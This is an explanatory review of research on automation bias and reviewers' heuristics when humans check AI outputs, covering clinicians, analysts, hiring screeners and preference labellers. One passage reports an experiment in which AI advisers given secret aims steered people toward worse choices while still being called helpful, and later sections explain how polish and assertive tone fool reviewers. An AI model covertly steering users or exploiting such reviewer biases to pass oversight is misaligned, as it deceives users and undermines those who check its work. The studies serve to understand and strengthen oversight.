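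Another 11 analysts did the task without the AI. Six of their analyses (55%) had serious flaws in method or code, compared with three of the 50 (6%) done with the agent. Their median time was 90 minutes, compared with 65 with the agent. According to 新智元, these 11 had chosen to work without AI, so they may have differed from the others in skill or motivation. The group is also so small that its result is consistent with a true rate of serious flaws anywhere from about 23% to 83%. Even so, the study gives little reason to think the analysts should have worked alone. The agent seems to have prevented many plain mistakes while making choices that the analysts might have wanted to make themselves.

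The study used one task with synthetic data, and its participants knew the methods but not the subject. Its main limitation is that the researchers told the agent to take a side. An ordinary agent may push less toward one side, though it would probably not be neutral. KIberblick reports that when the researchers ran the agent without an assigned side, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs.

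Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, found similar deference in hiring. They had 528 people screen applicants for 16 occupations using simulated AI recommendations. The main candidates were equally well qualified but differed in race, as indicated by the names and affinity groups on their CVs. Without an AI, or with an unbiased one, people selected the groups at equal rates. When the recommendations were severely biased towards one group, people followed them about 90% of the time. Either candidate could do the job, so no single choice was a mistake, but together the choices amounted to racial discrimination. Nobody was actually hiring, so real recruiters with a legal duty to treat applicants equally might resist biased recommendations more.

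### Doctors who could check the AI against outcomes

The analysts had no way of finding out that the agent's preferences were arbitrary. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether people correct an AI when they can see evidence against it. They recruited doctors through the survey platform Prolific, 105 for one experiment and 118 for another. Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients with a made-up disease. An AI had supposedly classified half as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless because the drug worked equally well in both groups.

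In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. Doctors treated 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. Each doctor therefore withheld the drug from about ten more patients in the second group than in the first, and about five of those would have recovered because of it. The doctors also rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, but they gave it 69.5 for highly sensitive patients and 51 for the others.

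In the second experiment, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Doctors gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the rest, and rated its effectiveness at 68 and 47 respectively, when the correct rating was zero.

Vinas and colleagues conclude that the doctors struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted the AI. The second experiment supports this better than the first. In the first experiment, an average doctor treated about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other. With samples this small, the difference between the two recovery rates has a standard error of about 14 points, so one doctor's observations could not rule out a real difference of 18 or 19 points, roughly what the doctors reported. A doctor who initially trusted the labels had no strong reason to stop after 60 patients. In the second experiment, each doctor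 saw about 35 treated patients and 25 untreated ones, who recovered equally often. The standard error there is about 12 points, so an average effectiveness rating of 57 is very hard to reconcile with what the doctors saw.

In both experiments, the doctors' ratings for "highly sensitive" patients were close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Many doctors may have answered the easier question of how often treated patients got better, without subtracting those who would have recovered anyway. The label must have influenced them too, because they rated the drug about 20 points lower for patients labelled less sensitive, even though treated patients recovered equally often under both labels.

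No group worked without labels, so the experiments can't show how much the AI added to the belief that a useless drug worked. People often form that belief unaided when most patients recover. The researchers had earlier found the same pattern among ordinary internet users, using labels not explicitly attributed to an AI, which suggests that any official-looking classification might have this effect. The doctors also had far less information than in a clinic, and no indication of whether the system had been validated. Vinas and colleagues think most of the doctors probably assumed it had.

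### Wrong advice compared with right advice

Medical trials more often compare doctors who get wrong advice with doctors who get right advice. Qazi and colleagues did this with ChatGPT-4o in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 participants were doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. In the summer of 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half could consult unaltered recommendations, and the other half could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases. Assessors who did not know each doctor's group scored the diagnosis, the evidence cited for and against it, and the proposed next steps.

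Doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). This understates the effect of each wrong recommendation because it averages over all six cases. If the groups did equally well on the three cases where both had sound advice, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT. If the rest were unaffected, the gap on those three cases was about 40 points among doctors who did consult it.

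Part of the gap between the two groups reflects the benefit of correct advice. Nobody in the trial worked without AI, and doctors who did might have scored between the two groups or outside that range. If they had scored 73%, the flawed advice would have done no net damage, and the whole gap would be the benefit of good advice that one group missed. The trial shows that the quality of the advice matters a great deal to doctors with AI training. Because every participant had taken the training, the trial can't show that it failed. The team's later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy on 72 doctors.

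The same problem affects the most often quoted figures on automation bias in radiology, which come from a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?* Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy dropped from 81.3% to 24.8% for moderately experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced ones.

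The 80% accuracy already includes the help of correct suggestions, so the gap between it and the 20% doesn't measure only the harm done by wrong ones. The residents studied by Cîrlig and colleagues matched the experts' BI-RADS category in fewer than half of their unaided readings. The two studies used different images and readers, so their results can't simply be combined, but they suggest that correct suggestions in the older experiment may have raised accuracy about as much as wrong ones lowered it.

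### Later studies with an unaided comparison

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim et al., 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) in 20 brain scans. They read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with a commercial AI program and once without it. In half of the scans, the program had marked at least one aneurysm that was not there. The readings without the program made it possible to measure how much this wrong advice harmed the radiologists' performance.

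These false alarms made the radiologists more suspicious than when they read alone, and the inexperienced ones also recommended more intensive follow-up. Radiologists at every level of experience read faster with the AI. Nine readers and 20 scans are too few for a precise estimate, but the program actually made these mistakes, so they are more realistic than ones invented by a researcher.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a larger simulated study of 223 health professionals with an unaided baseline. Wrong AI advice made them significantly less accurate than they were alone. Correct advice made a right decision ten times as likely, according to the review. This presumably means ten times the odds, because the probability could rise tenfold only if they were right at most a tenth of the time without it.

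Later studies confirm that wrong suggestions can make people less accurate than they would be unaided, but they don't show accuracy generally falling to 20%. The residents in the study by Cîrlig and colleagues changed under a tenth of their classifications after seeing an AI's rating, and wrong advice overturned correct judgements in only about 7% of the assisted estimates that Rosbach and colleagues collected. In both studies, participants had recorded their own reading weeks before they saw the AI's, whereas Dratsch and colleagues showed the suggestion from the start. This may explain much of the difference, but it remains a guess because the tasks, systems and ways of counting also differed.

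Outside medicine, Sabour, Liu and 14 colleagues tested AI advisers with hidden aims. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes the experiment, in which 233 people rated options in everyday decisions, such as buying a fitness tracker or handling criticism at work, before and after talking to an AI adviser. Each decision had one option that the researchers had designed to be best and three worse ones. Some advisers were neutral, and others had secret instructions to promote a worse option. Those with secret instructions multiplied the odds of preferring a worse option by roughly five to eight. The shift was up to 38 percentage points in the financial decisions and up to 20 in the emotional ones. Between 76% and 87% of the people they had misled still called them helpful. The researchers' view of which option was best is open to dispute for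 a decision such as how to handle a fight with a friend.

### Which figures can be compared

The table groups the results by what the researchers compared. Figures from different groups answer different questions, even when both are percentages.

| Comparison | Study | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI favours one acceptable option or another | Herdagdelen and colleagues | 50 analysts | 86% of choices follow the AI; 50% expected by chance |
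| AI favours one acceptable option or another | Wilson and colleagues | 528 people screening applicants | About 90% of choices follow severe bias; groups chosen equally without it |
| Meaningless AI label, high or low | Vinas and colleagues | 105 and 118 doctors | Treatment rate differs by 34 and 42 points |
| Wrong advice or right advice | Qazi and colleagues | 44 doctors | Score 14 points lower over six cases, three of them with wrong advice |
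| Wrong advice or right advice | Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | Accuracy 37 to 60 points lower, depending on experience |
| Adviser with a hidden aim or neutral adviser | Sabour and colleagues | 233 people | Shift of up to 38 points towards worse options |
| False alarm from AI or no AI | Kim and colleagues | 9 radiologists | More suspicion of aneurysms |

The 86% and the 90% are comparable because in both studies one would expect an even split without the AI's influence. They show similar deference, 36 and 40 points above that level. The two figures on wrong and right advice are roughly comparable once the 14 points are converted to about 28 for the cases that had wrong advice. The remaining gap may exist because the radiologists saw every suggestion, while the doctors could choose whether to look.

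The first two figures aren't comparable to the 20% accuracy in the mammogram experiment. People who follow arbitrary advice on a matter of taste 86% of the time wouldn't necessarily accept 86% of outright mistakes. The analysts who worked with the agent produced few seriously flawed analyses, which is some evidence that they, or the agent, still caught such mistakes.

### Planted errors, simulated systems and deception

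In the mammogram experiment, 30% of the suggestions after the first ten were wrong. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, the group given flawed recommendations received them in half of its cases. Few organisations would knowingly keep a system that was wrong this often.

Applying the same rates to a better system gives a misleading result. Suppose the very experienced radiologists worked with an AI that was wrong 5% of the time, and that they misrated 54.5% of the mammograms with wrong suggestions and 17.7% of those with right ones, as they did in the experiment. They would then misrate

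0.05 × 54.5% + 0.95 × 17.7% ≈ 19.5%

of all mammograms, nearly four times the AI's own error rate. Almost all of this would come from cases where the AI was right. Radiologists who worked with such a system for months would probably notice how reliable it was and overrule it less often, which would reduce that part of the error. They would probably also miss a larger share of its rare mistakes. Both figures in the sum would change, so the experiment can't supply the answer for daily practice.

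The radiologists' deference was more reasonable than it looks, because the researchers in effect misled them about the AI's accuracy, much as Rastogi and colleagues misled their participants with the figure of 85%. If 30% of the suggestions had been wrong from the start, the chance of ten correct ones in a row would have been 0.7 to the tenth power, or about 3%, so the radiologists had good grounds for thinking that the system was much better than it turned out to be. With no other information, a standard rule for estimating a rate from a short run (add one to the errors and two to the total) gives an error rate of 1 in 12, or about 8%.

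These experiments are therefore most informative about systems whose accuracy has dropped without the reviewers knowing. This happens in practice, for example when a model is given images from a new scanner or its supplier changes it overnight. If a system's error rate is stable and reviewers know it, the same figures probably understate how well they match their trust to the system's accuracy.

It is harder to say which way the artificial errors bias the results. A real AI tends to fail on difficult cases, where the reviewer is also likely to struggle, so real mistakes may be harder to catch than planted ones. But a researcher who wants a fair test will plant plausible mistakes, which may be subtler than the ones the system would make. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the mammogram experiment measured how radiologists responded to what they thought was an AI, not to a working product.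 Participants in simulated studies also don't risk harming a patient or their own careers, while clinicians in practice have other information to draw on and often a colleague to ask.

### Telling anchoring from trust, persuasion and saved effort

KIberblick presents the analysts' behaviour as anchoring. In 77% of the choices, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position, which fits anchoring. But the agent also gave reasons, wrote the code and presumably seemed competent. An analyst could have followed it because its option came first, because they trusted it, because its argument convinced them, or because considering the alternative was more work. The coin flip proves that the agent's preference caused the choice but doesn't show which of these reasons was responsible.

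In the 38 cases where analysts stated a preference before the agent answered, they switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed and 6% of the time when it agreed. One analyst spent over 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a plan, then accepted the agent's objections to two parts of it in a single line. Anchoring on the first answer should have led these analysts to keep their own, so persuasion or trust explains their behaviour better. But 38 cases are few, and the analysts chose whether to answer first, so these cases may differ from the rest. A proper test would randomly assign who answers first.

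To measure anchoring apart from trust, an experimenter can show everyone the same answer but tell them different things about its source. One group of pathologists might see "70% tumour cells" and learn that the number came from a random generator, while another group learns that it came from an accurate AI. Any pull towards 70% in the first group would be anchoring, and any additional pull in the second would come from trust. None of the studies in the table included a group that knew the answer was random. Random numbers had a weak effect in Schley and Weingarten's meta-analysis, so trust would probably account for most of the pull. Asking people how much they trust the AI is a poor substitute. The doctors in the first drug experiment rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average, and those ratings did not predict how far they followed its labels.

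Measuring persuasion requires comparing a bare answer with the same answer accompanied by arguments. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* takes this approach in radiology by varying the format of the explanation. According to the paper, earlier work mostly looked at whether the model's diagnosis was correct and neglected how the explanations affected doctors' decisions. Sabour and colleagues gave one of their two misaligned advisers a set of established influence tactics. Comparing the two advisers shows what the tactics added, but it doesn't isolate the effect of argument, because both could argue for their option.

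To test whether reviewers accept AI answers to save effort, an experiment can vary how much work it takes to check the AI or choose differently. On 39% of the choices, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, which may mean they were avoiding work or had no opinion. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which twenty professionals thought aloud while doing a data-science hiring test with an AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to hand in invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and scrutinised the agent's work, even though this meant finishing less of the test. This looks like a trade between effort and accuracy, but the participants chose how much to delegate, and weaker ones may have delegated more because they could not do the work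 themselves. An experimenter could settle this by making the check easier for a random half of the participants, for example by highlighting the relevant lines of code. That half should catch more errors if saving effort is the cause, but the easier check should make less difference if the cause is anchoring.

The drug experiments need yet another design, because the doctors' choices determined what they learned. In the first experiment, they treated nearly all the "highly sensitive" patients, which left only about three untreated ones for comparison. Their ratings could have come from a biased reading of the evidence or from a reasonable reading of lopsided evidence. If the experimenter decided who received the drug and gave it to half of each group, every doctor would see a fair comparison. Doctors who still rated the drug higher for one label would then be misreading the evidence. If the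 difference disappeared, that would show that the AI had misled them mainly by influencing which patients they treated.

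## Judging an output by its resemblance to a correct one

A reviewer who gives the AI no special trust can still rely on representativeness and accept a wrong answer because it looks like a right one. Resemblance is often a good guide, because typical cases tend to be common. It misleads when wrong answers look typical too, or when reviewers forget how often the AI gets this kind of task right.

### The engineers and the lawyers

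The best-known test is in Kahneman and Tversky's *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973). They told 85 people that psychologists had written short descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and showed them five of the descriptions, supposedly picked at random. Another 86 people read the same five but were told there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Participants estimated the probability that each man was an engineer, and were offered a bonus for coming close to experts' estimates. One of the men, Jack, was described as careful and conservative, with no interest in politics and a liking for carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

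The proportions should have made a large difference. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest when written in odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Here the likelihood ratio is how many times more common a description like Jack's is among engineers than among lawyers. Both groups read the same descriptions, so only their starting odds differed, 30/70 for the first group and 70/30 for the second. The second group's odds should therefore have been 5.44 times the first group's for every description. If the first group gave a man a 50% chance of being an engineer, the second should have given him 84%. The average estimates were 50% in the first group and 55% in the second.

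People used the proportions correctly when they had no description of the man, answering 30% in one group and 70% in the other. The researchers also described a man named Dick as 30, married, able and well liked by his colleagues, which gave no clue to his profession. The median estimate for him was 50% in both groups, so even an uninformative description led people to ignore the base rate.

A warning that the evidence is weak may not help much. In another of the 1973 experiments, people read sketches of five schoolboys and ranked nine fields by how likely each boy was to be studying them years later. The researchers told one group that such predictions are right about 55% of the time, and another group about 27%. The second group was less confident, giving its first choices a 56% chance of being right on average, compared with 70% in the first group. But its rankings were no closer to the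 actual popularity of the fields. If reviewers react the same way, telling them that a polished answer proves little could make them less sure of their verdicts without changing the verdicts.

Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988), in *Presentation and Content*, questioned whether people generally neglect base rates. They argued that people's use of base rates depends on how they understand the problem, and that the stated proportions are relevant to the engineer–lawyer problem only if the descriptions are a random sample. AI outputs often reach reviewers without random sampling. An auditor with a random sample should start from the system's overall error rate. A reviewer who receives only the cases the AI was unsure about should start from the error rate in those cases, which is probably much higher, and disregard the accuracy figure in the supplier's brochure.

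### Linda and the appeal of detail

The Linda problem shows how extra detail can make a claim more convincing while making it less probable. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described Linda as 31, single, outspoken and very bright, a former philosophy student who had cared about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that she was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second. The second cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. This mistake is called the conjunction fallacy.

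A separate group of 88 students had ranked the statements by how much Linda resembled the typical member of each class. Of these, 85% put feminist first, feminist bank teller second and bank teller last. Adding a detail that fits Linda to a statement makes the resemblance closer, but it cannot raise the probability that the statement is true.

The error persisted when the researchers offered 58 students an argument for each answer, with 65% preferring the one that appealed to resemblance. When 60 students had to choose which statement to bet on, 56% still chose the narrower statement. Training in statistics helped when students could see both statements together. Of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the mistake.

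Knowledge of the subject helped less. Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 specialists in internal medicine short cases and asked them to rank possible symptoms by probability. One patient had a blood clot in the lung, which typically causes shortness of breath and very rarely causes partial paralysis. The doctors tended to rank the combination of both symptoms as more probable than partial paralysis. They made this kind of error in an average of 91% of direct comparisons, and 60 of the 62 who were asked confirmed that they had read the question as intended.

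An experiment at a 1982 forecasting conference is closer to how people review AI outputs, because each of the 115 participants, mostly professional analysts, saw only one version. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. Their average was 0.14%. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. Their average was 0.47%. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, which made the scenario seem more plausible.

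An AI's answer often includes reasons, dates and names, any of which could be wrong. If an answer contains ten independent claims and each has a 98% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 82%. Each fitting detail should therefore make a reviewer less confident in the whole answer, not more, unless the details are evidence that the system has found a good source. Details do help a reviewer who checks them, because a specific claim is easier to test than a vague one.

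The conjunction rule applies only when one claim contains the other. When a labeller compares two answers, usually neither contains the other, so preferring the more detailed one does not break the rule.

### Whether frequency wording removes the error

Tversky and Kahneman found that a small change of wording could prevent many of these errors. They asked 147 students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Sixty-five percent gave the second a higher figure. When the researchers told other students that the survey covered 100 men and asked how many belonged to each group, 25% made the error. The rate fell to 11% when students also estimated how many men were over 55. Tversky and Kahneman thought that counting people made it easier to see that one group is part of the other.

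Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, pointed to a different part of the wording, the word "probable". In everyday speech it can mean plausible or credible, and Linda is a more credible feminist bank teller than a plain bank teller. They had 18 students in Munich solve the Linda problem and then explain the word "probability" to an imaginary foreigner. Fifteen broke the conjunction rule, and only 7 of the group's 39 paraphrases had a mathematical meaning. When asked how many of 200 women like Linda were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers, none of 20 students broke the rule in one study and 3 of 23 did in another.

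They then tried to separate the effect of the word "probability" from the effect of counting. Students read about 200 women, one of whom was Linda, but had to estimate a probability. Sixteen of 24 (67%) broke the conjunction rule, so mentioning a group of known size was not enough to prevent violations. Hertwig and Gigerenzer concluded that most people in the original experiments had given a sensible answer to a different question. Similarly, a reviewer who is asked how probable it is that an AI's answer is correct might report how plausible it seems. That would not be bad reasoning, but readers of the rating would still be wrong to treat it as a probability.

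The two sides then ran experiments together. In *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001), each participant estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted either the broad category or the narrow one, but never both. Hertwig suspected that some people read "bank tellers and feminists" as everyone in either group, so the researchers also tested the clumsier wording "bank tellers and are feminists". The table gives the average estimates.

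| Other items on the list | Bank tellers | Bank tellers and feminists | Bank tellers and are feminists |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| None | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| Five, ranked before estimating | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |

With the clearer phrase, frequency wording removed the effect only when Linda's possible occupation appeared without other items. Both sides agreed that other items lead people to compare, which makes the error more likely, but they still disagreed about why. Kahneman thought that comparison encouraged people to judge by resemblance, while a single item made them read the words closely. Hertwig pointed out that the five extra items had mainly lowered the estimate for bank tellers, so a researcher could make the effect appear or disappear by choosing the items.

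A much larger replication went against the ambiguity explanation. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, gave 1,032 people the version with no other items. The average estimates were 9.9 for bank tellers, 18.8 with "and", and 19.6 with "and are". The second story from the joint experiments, about a bohemian named James who might be an artist, a Republican or both, produced no effect. The error therefore depends on the content, and reviewers may not make it with every output that contains a fitting detail.

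Frequency wording works best when people can see both categories and compare them. A reviewer usually sees one output without a less detailed version to compare it with, so the wording of the question is unlikely to prevent this error. Counts may still help reviewers use base rates.

### What polish is worth as evidence

Suppose a reviewer has five minutes to check an AI's summary of a contract that would take an hour to read. The reviewer has seen many good summaries and knows they usually have clear headings, the right legal terms, references to clauses and no awkward sentences. Comparing the new summary with those takes seconds. If the reviewer relies on that comparison, they have judged whether the summary looks like a good one instead of whether it is right.

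This procedure leaves out how often wrong answers look just as good. Suppose 99% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones are polished. Seeing that an answer is polished then multiplies the odds that it is right by the likelihood ratio, 0.99/0.90, or 1.1. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the odds rise from 19:1 to 20.9:1, and the probability from 95% to 95.4%. On a hard task where the AI is right half the time, the probability rises from 50% to 52.4%.

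| | Before looking | If polished | If not polished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine task | 95% right | 95.4% right | 65.5% right |
| Hard task | 50% right | 52.4% right | 9.1% right |

A lack of polish is much stronger evidence, because it is ten times as common among wrong answers as among right ones. Reviewers are therefore sensible to look harder at clumsy answers, but they are mistaken if they treat polish as proof that an answer is right.

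The reviewer may know from experience that nearly all right answers are polished, and conclude that nearly all polished answers are right. That conclusion is true on the routine task, but only because nearly all answers there are right. On the hard task, it is badly wrong. A reviewer who feels 90% sure that any polished answer is right is slightly too suspicious on the routine task and far too trusting on the hard one.

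Accepting polished answers and rejecting the rest would work poorly even for the routine task. Of 10,000 answers, 500 are wrong. The reviewer would miss 450 of these and reject 95 right answers. If each rejected right answer were replaced with a wrong one, 545 errors would remain, compared with 500 without any review.

Several signs of quality together can also make weak evidence feel strong. If clear structure, correct terminology and a confident tone each had a likelihood ratio of 1.1 and were independent, together they would raise the probability that an output on the hard task is correct from 50% to 57%. But a model that produces one of these signs usually produces the others. If the three always appear together, they count as a single piece of evidence, and the probability is still 52.4%.

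### Alerts about rare events

Base-rate neglect can also make a reviewer see too many problems. Suppose an auditor reads alerts from a program that looks for rule violations in a chatbot's replies, and 1% of the replies are violations. The program flags 80% of the violations (its sensitivity) and does not flag 90% of the harmless replies (its specificity). *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) uses the same figures for breast cancer screening, where doctors often mistake the sensitivity for the chance that a woman with a positive test has cancer.

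Of 10,000 replies, 100 are violations, and the program flags 80 of them. It also flags 990 of the 9,900 harmless replies. Only 80 of the 1,070 alerts, about 7%, are real. An auditor who assumes each alert has an 80% chance of being real would infer about 856 violations, more than eight times the true number.

The auditor will read the flagged replies. Suppose the auditor's judgement is as accurate as the program's and independent of it. When the auditor agrees that a reply is a violation, the odds that it is one rise by a factor of 8 (80% divided by 10%), from 80/990 to about 0.65. The probability is then 39%, so the reply is still more likely to be harmless. In practice, agreement is weaker evidence than this, because the program flags replies that resemble violations, and the same resemblance will sway a person who judges by appearance.

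### An AI that sees a rare disease too often

Von Felten and colleagues tested what happens when an AI's errors make a disease seem more or less common than it is. They recruited 48 people in Britain through Prolific and analysed the answers of 46. The participants were mostly lay people, who rated their medical expertise at 2.85 out of 7 on average. They saw fictitious patients with non-specific symptoms and decided whether each had a common cold, influenza or dengue fever. The instructions called colds the most prevalent human disease, influenza common and dengue very rare, with only six locally acquired cases reported in Europe.

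For each patient, participants gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and could then change their own. They diagnosed 60 patients with each of two AI systems, in random order. The researchers had trained one system on equal numbers of cases of the three diseases, and the other on data in which about 90% of the cases were dengue, so it diagnosed dengue too often. On test data, the balanced system was right 82% of the time and the unbalanced one 73%, but the researchers chose the 60 patients so that each system diagnosed exactly half of them correctly. Any difference in how participants relied on the two systems therefore could not come from a difference in accuracy on those patients.

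The researchers measured reliance only where the participant and the AI disagreed and one of them was right, because agreement doesn't show who influenced whom. Relative AI reliance is the rate at which participants switched to the AI's diagnosis when their first diagnosis was wrong and the AI's was right. Relative self-reliance is the rate at which they kept their first diagnosis when it was right and the AI's was wrong. Someone who always recognised the better answer would score 1 on both.

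| | Balanced AI | Unbalanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.58 | 0.75 |

Both differences were statistically significant, and the researchers had registered these comparisons in advance. Von Felten and colleagues think that participants noticed that the unbalanced system tended to diagnose dengue and largely stopped following its advice, even when it was right. With the balanced AI, participants gave up their first answer in 55% of the cases where the advice was right and 42% of those where it was wrong. With the unbalanced AI, the figures were 12% and 25%. Participants were therefore more likely to change their minds when the advice was wrong, which suggests a worse problem than too little reliance.

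The results on base rates are less clear. Before seeing advice, participants chose dengue less often than a cold, so they had not ignored its rarity. They chose influenza about as often as a cold, which the researchers count as base-rate neglect. The balanced AI's advice reduced the odds of choosing dengue over a cold by about a fifth, while the unbalanced AI's advice raised them by nearly 60%. As the trials went on, participants' first diagnoses, made before they saw the advice, also shifted toward dengue when they were using the unbalanced AI and away from dengue and influenza when they were using the balanced one. The researchers conclude that a biased AI can amplify base-rate neglect and an unbiased one can reduce it. They treat this part of the analysis as exploratory because they changed their methods after registering the study and added the trends over time even later.

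The experiment also judged people by two conflicting standards. The instructions said that dengue was very rare, but the researchers drew the patients from artificial data in which the three diseases were equally common. A participant who took the instructions seriously and almost never chose dengue would often have been marked wrong. They would also have rejected most of the unbalanced AI's advice, including its correct diagnoses of dengue, and so scored low on AI reliance. Some participants who seemed not to recognise good advice may therefore have been applying the stated base rate rather than neglecting it.

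The study did not test representativeness. Influenza may have been a popular choice because the symptoms looked like influenza, but the researchers did not measure how closely the symptoms matched people's idea of each disease, or vary the stated base rates as Kahneman and Tversky had done with the engineers and lawyers. They acknowledge that anchoring could explain part of the pattern. The study used 46 lay participants, artificial patients and an AI that was wrong half the time, so the results are weak evidence of how doctors would use a system they knew well. The more useful finding for oversight is that participants relied very differently on two systems with the same visible accuracy because the systems' mistakes followed different patterns.

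### Length, tone and fluency in preference labels

Labellers who choose the better of two AI answers are especially susceptible to the influence of style, because style is part of what they judge. A clear answer is better than a muddled one, other things being equal. Style biases the labels when it raises ratings by more than the real difference in quality, and especially when it makes inaccurate answers seem accurate.

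Much of the evidence on length is correlational. *Rethinking LLM-based Preference Evaluation* (2024) examined 14 widely used preference datasets and found that the answers people chose were generally longer than those they rejected. It also tested ten reward models, which learn from such labels to score new answers, and found that their scores rose with length too. The paper attributes the pattern to labellers' preference for detail. But longer answers may have won because they were more complete, and a comparison of existing labels can't separate the effect of length from that of completeness. An experimenter could test for an effect of length itself by padding one copy of an answer without adding information and checking whether labellers prefer it.

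In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2024), Hosking and colleagues tested the effect of confident tone more directly. They generated answers that varied in assertiveness and complexity, asked people to judge them for particular kinds of error, and reported that assertiveness strongly biased judgements of factual accuracy. This is better evidence of bias than the length correlation, because the researchers varied the tone themselves and a factual claim can be checked. They also found that overall preference scores gave too little weight to factual accuracy and to faithfulness, meaning whether an answer stays true to its source material. The experiment used an earlier generation of models, so the size of the effect may be different today.

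The result fits representativeness, since an assertive answer sounds like an expert's. But people learn from conversation that a speaker who sounds certain often has good grounds, and a labeller may apply that lesson to a machine whose tone is a poor guide to its accuracy. Hedged answers may also point labellers to where errors could be. Telling labellers that the tone was chosen at random would help to distinguish these explanations. Labellers who had treated tone as evidence of accuracy should then disregard it, whereas an impression of expertise might persist.

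*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) provides the evidence on fluency. Evaluators scored answers from several anonymous language models in three rounds. They often confused correctness with other criteria, such as relevance and consistency. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface features, and wrong but well-formed answers passed as credible. This is very close to what representativeness would predict, but the finding is an interpretation of how people behaved across the rounds. The researchers changed both the tasks and the scoring methods between rounds, so tiredness or a less suitable scoring sheet could have contributed. Answers that are good in one respect also tend to be good in others, so evaluators could appear to confuse the criteria even if they scored each one carefully.

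A labeller who is asked only which answer is better can judge style instead of accuracy without breaking any instruction. Asking separately about factual errors gives the labeller a question with a right answer, so the bias can be measured. It does not remove the bias, since assertive answers misled people in the 2024 experiment even though they were judging factual errors.

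## Judging error rates by the cases that come to mind

Reviewers seldom have a reliable figure for how often the AI is wrong (the base rate), so they must estimate it from experience, which often means from the failures they remember.

Reviewers who judge error rates by the cases that come to mind are using the availability heuristic. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, argued that it usually works, because common things are easier to recall than rare ones. People don't have to recall any examples, since they can sense how easy it would be. In one test, 42 people had seven seconds to estimate how many words they could make from nine letters in two minutes. Across 16 such problems, the average estimates correlated at 0.96 with the number of words people produced.

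### The letter experiment

In the best-known experiment in the 1973 paper, 152 people judged whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 participants chose first place for most of them. For each letter, the median estimate was that it appears first twice as often as third. In a variant of the experiment, paying people for accuracy made no difference. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people made this error because words beginning with K, for example, come to mind more easily than words with K in third place, such as "ask".

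The result replicated well in the one attempt that FORRT's *Availability*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists. In that attempt, part of the 2016 project Many Labs 3, about 2,900 people also thought the letters were more common in first position, by half a standard deviation on average.

The explanation that people judge by ease of recall is less secure. Lopes and Oden objected in 1991 that the five letters were unusual, since 12 of the 20 English consonants are more common in first place than in third. Someone who knew only this general pattern would get these five wrong without relying on ease of recall. Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer took up this objection in *Are Judgments of the Positional Frequencies of Letters Systematically Biased* (1998). They measured availability directly by counting how many German words people could produce with a letter in first or second place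 and timing how fast they produced one. Both measures predicted that people would think every letter at least as common in first place as in second. But in three studies, people's judgements closely followed the true order of the letters, although they overestimated low frequencies and underestimated high ones.

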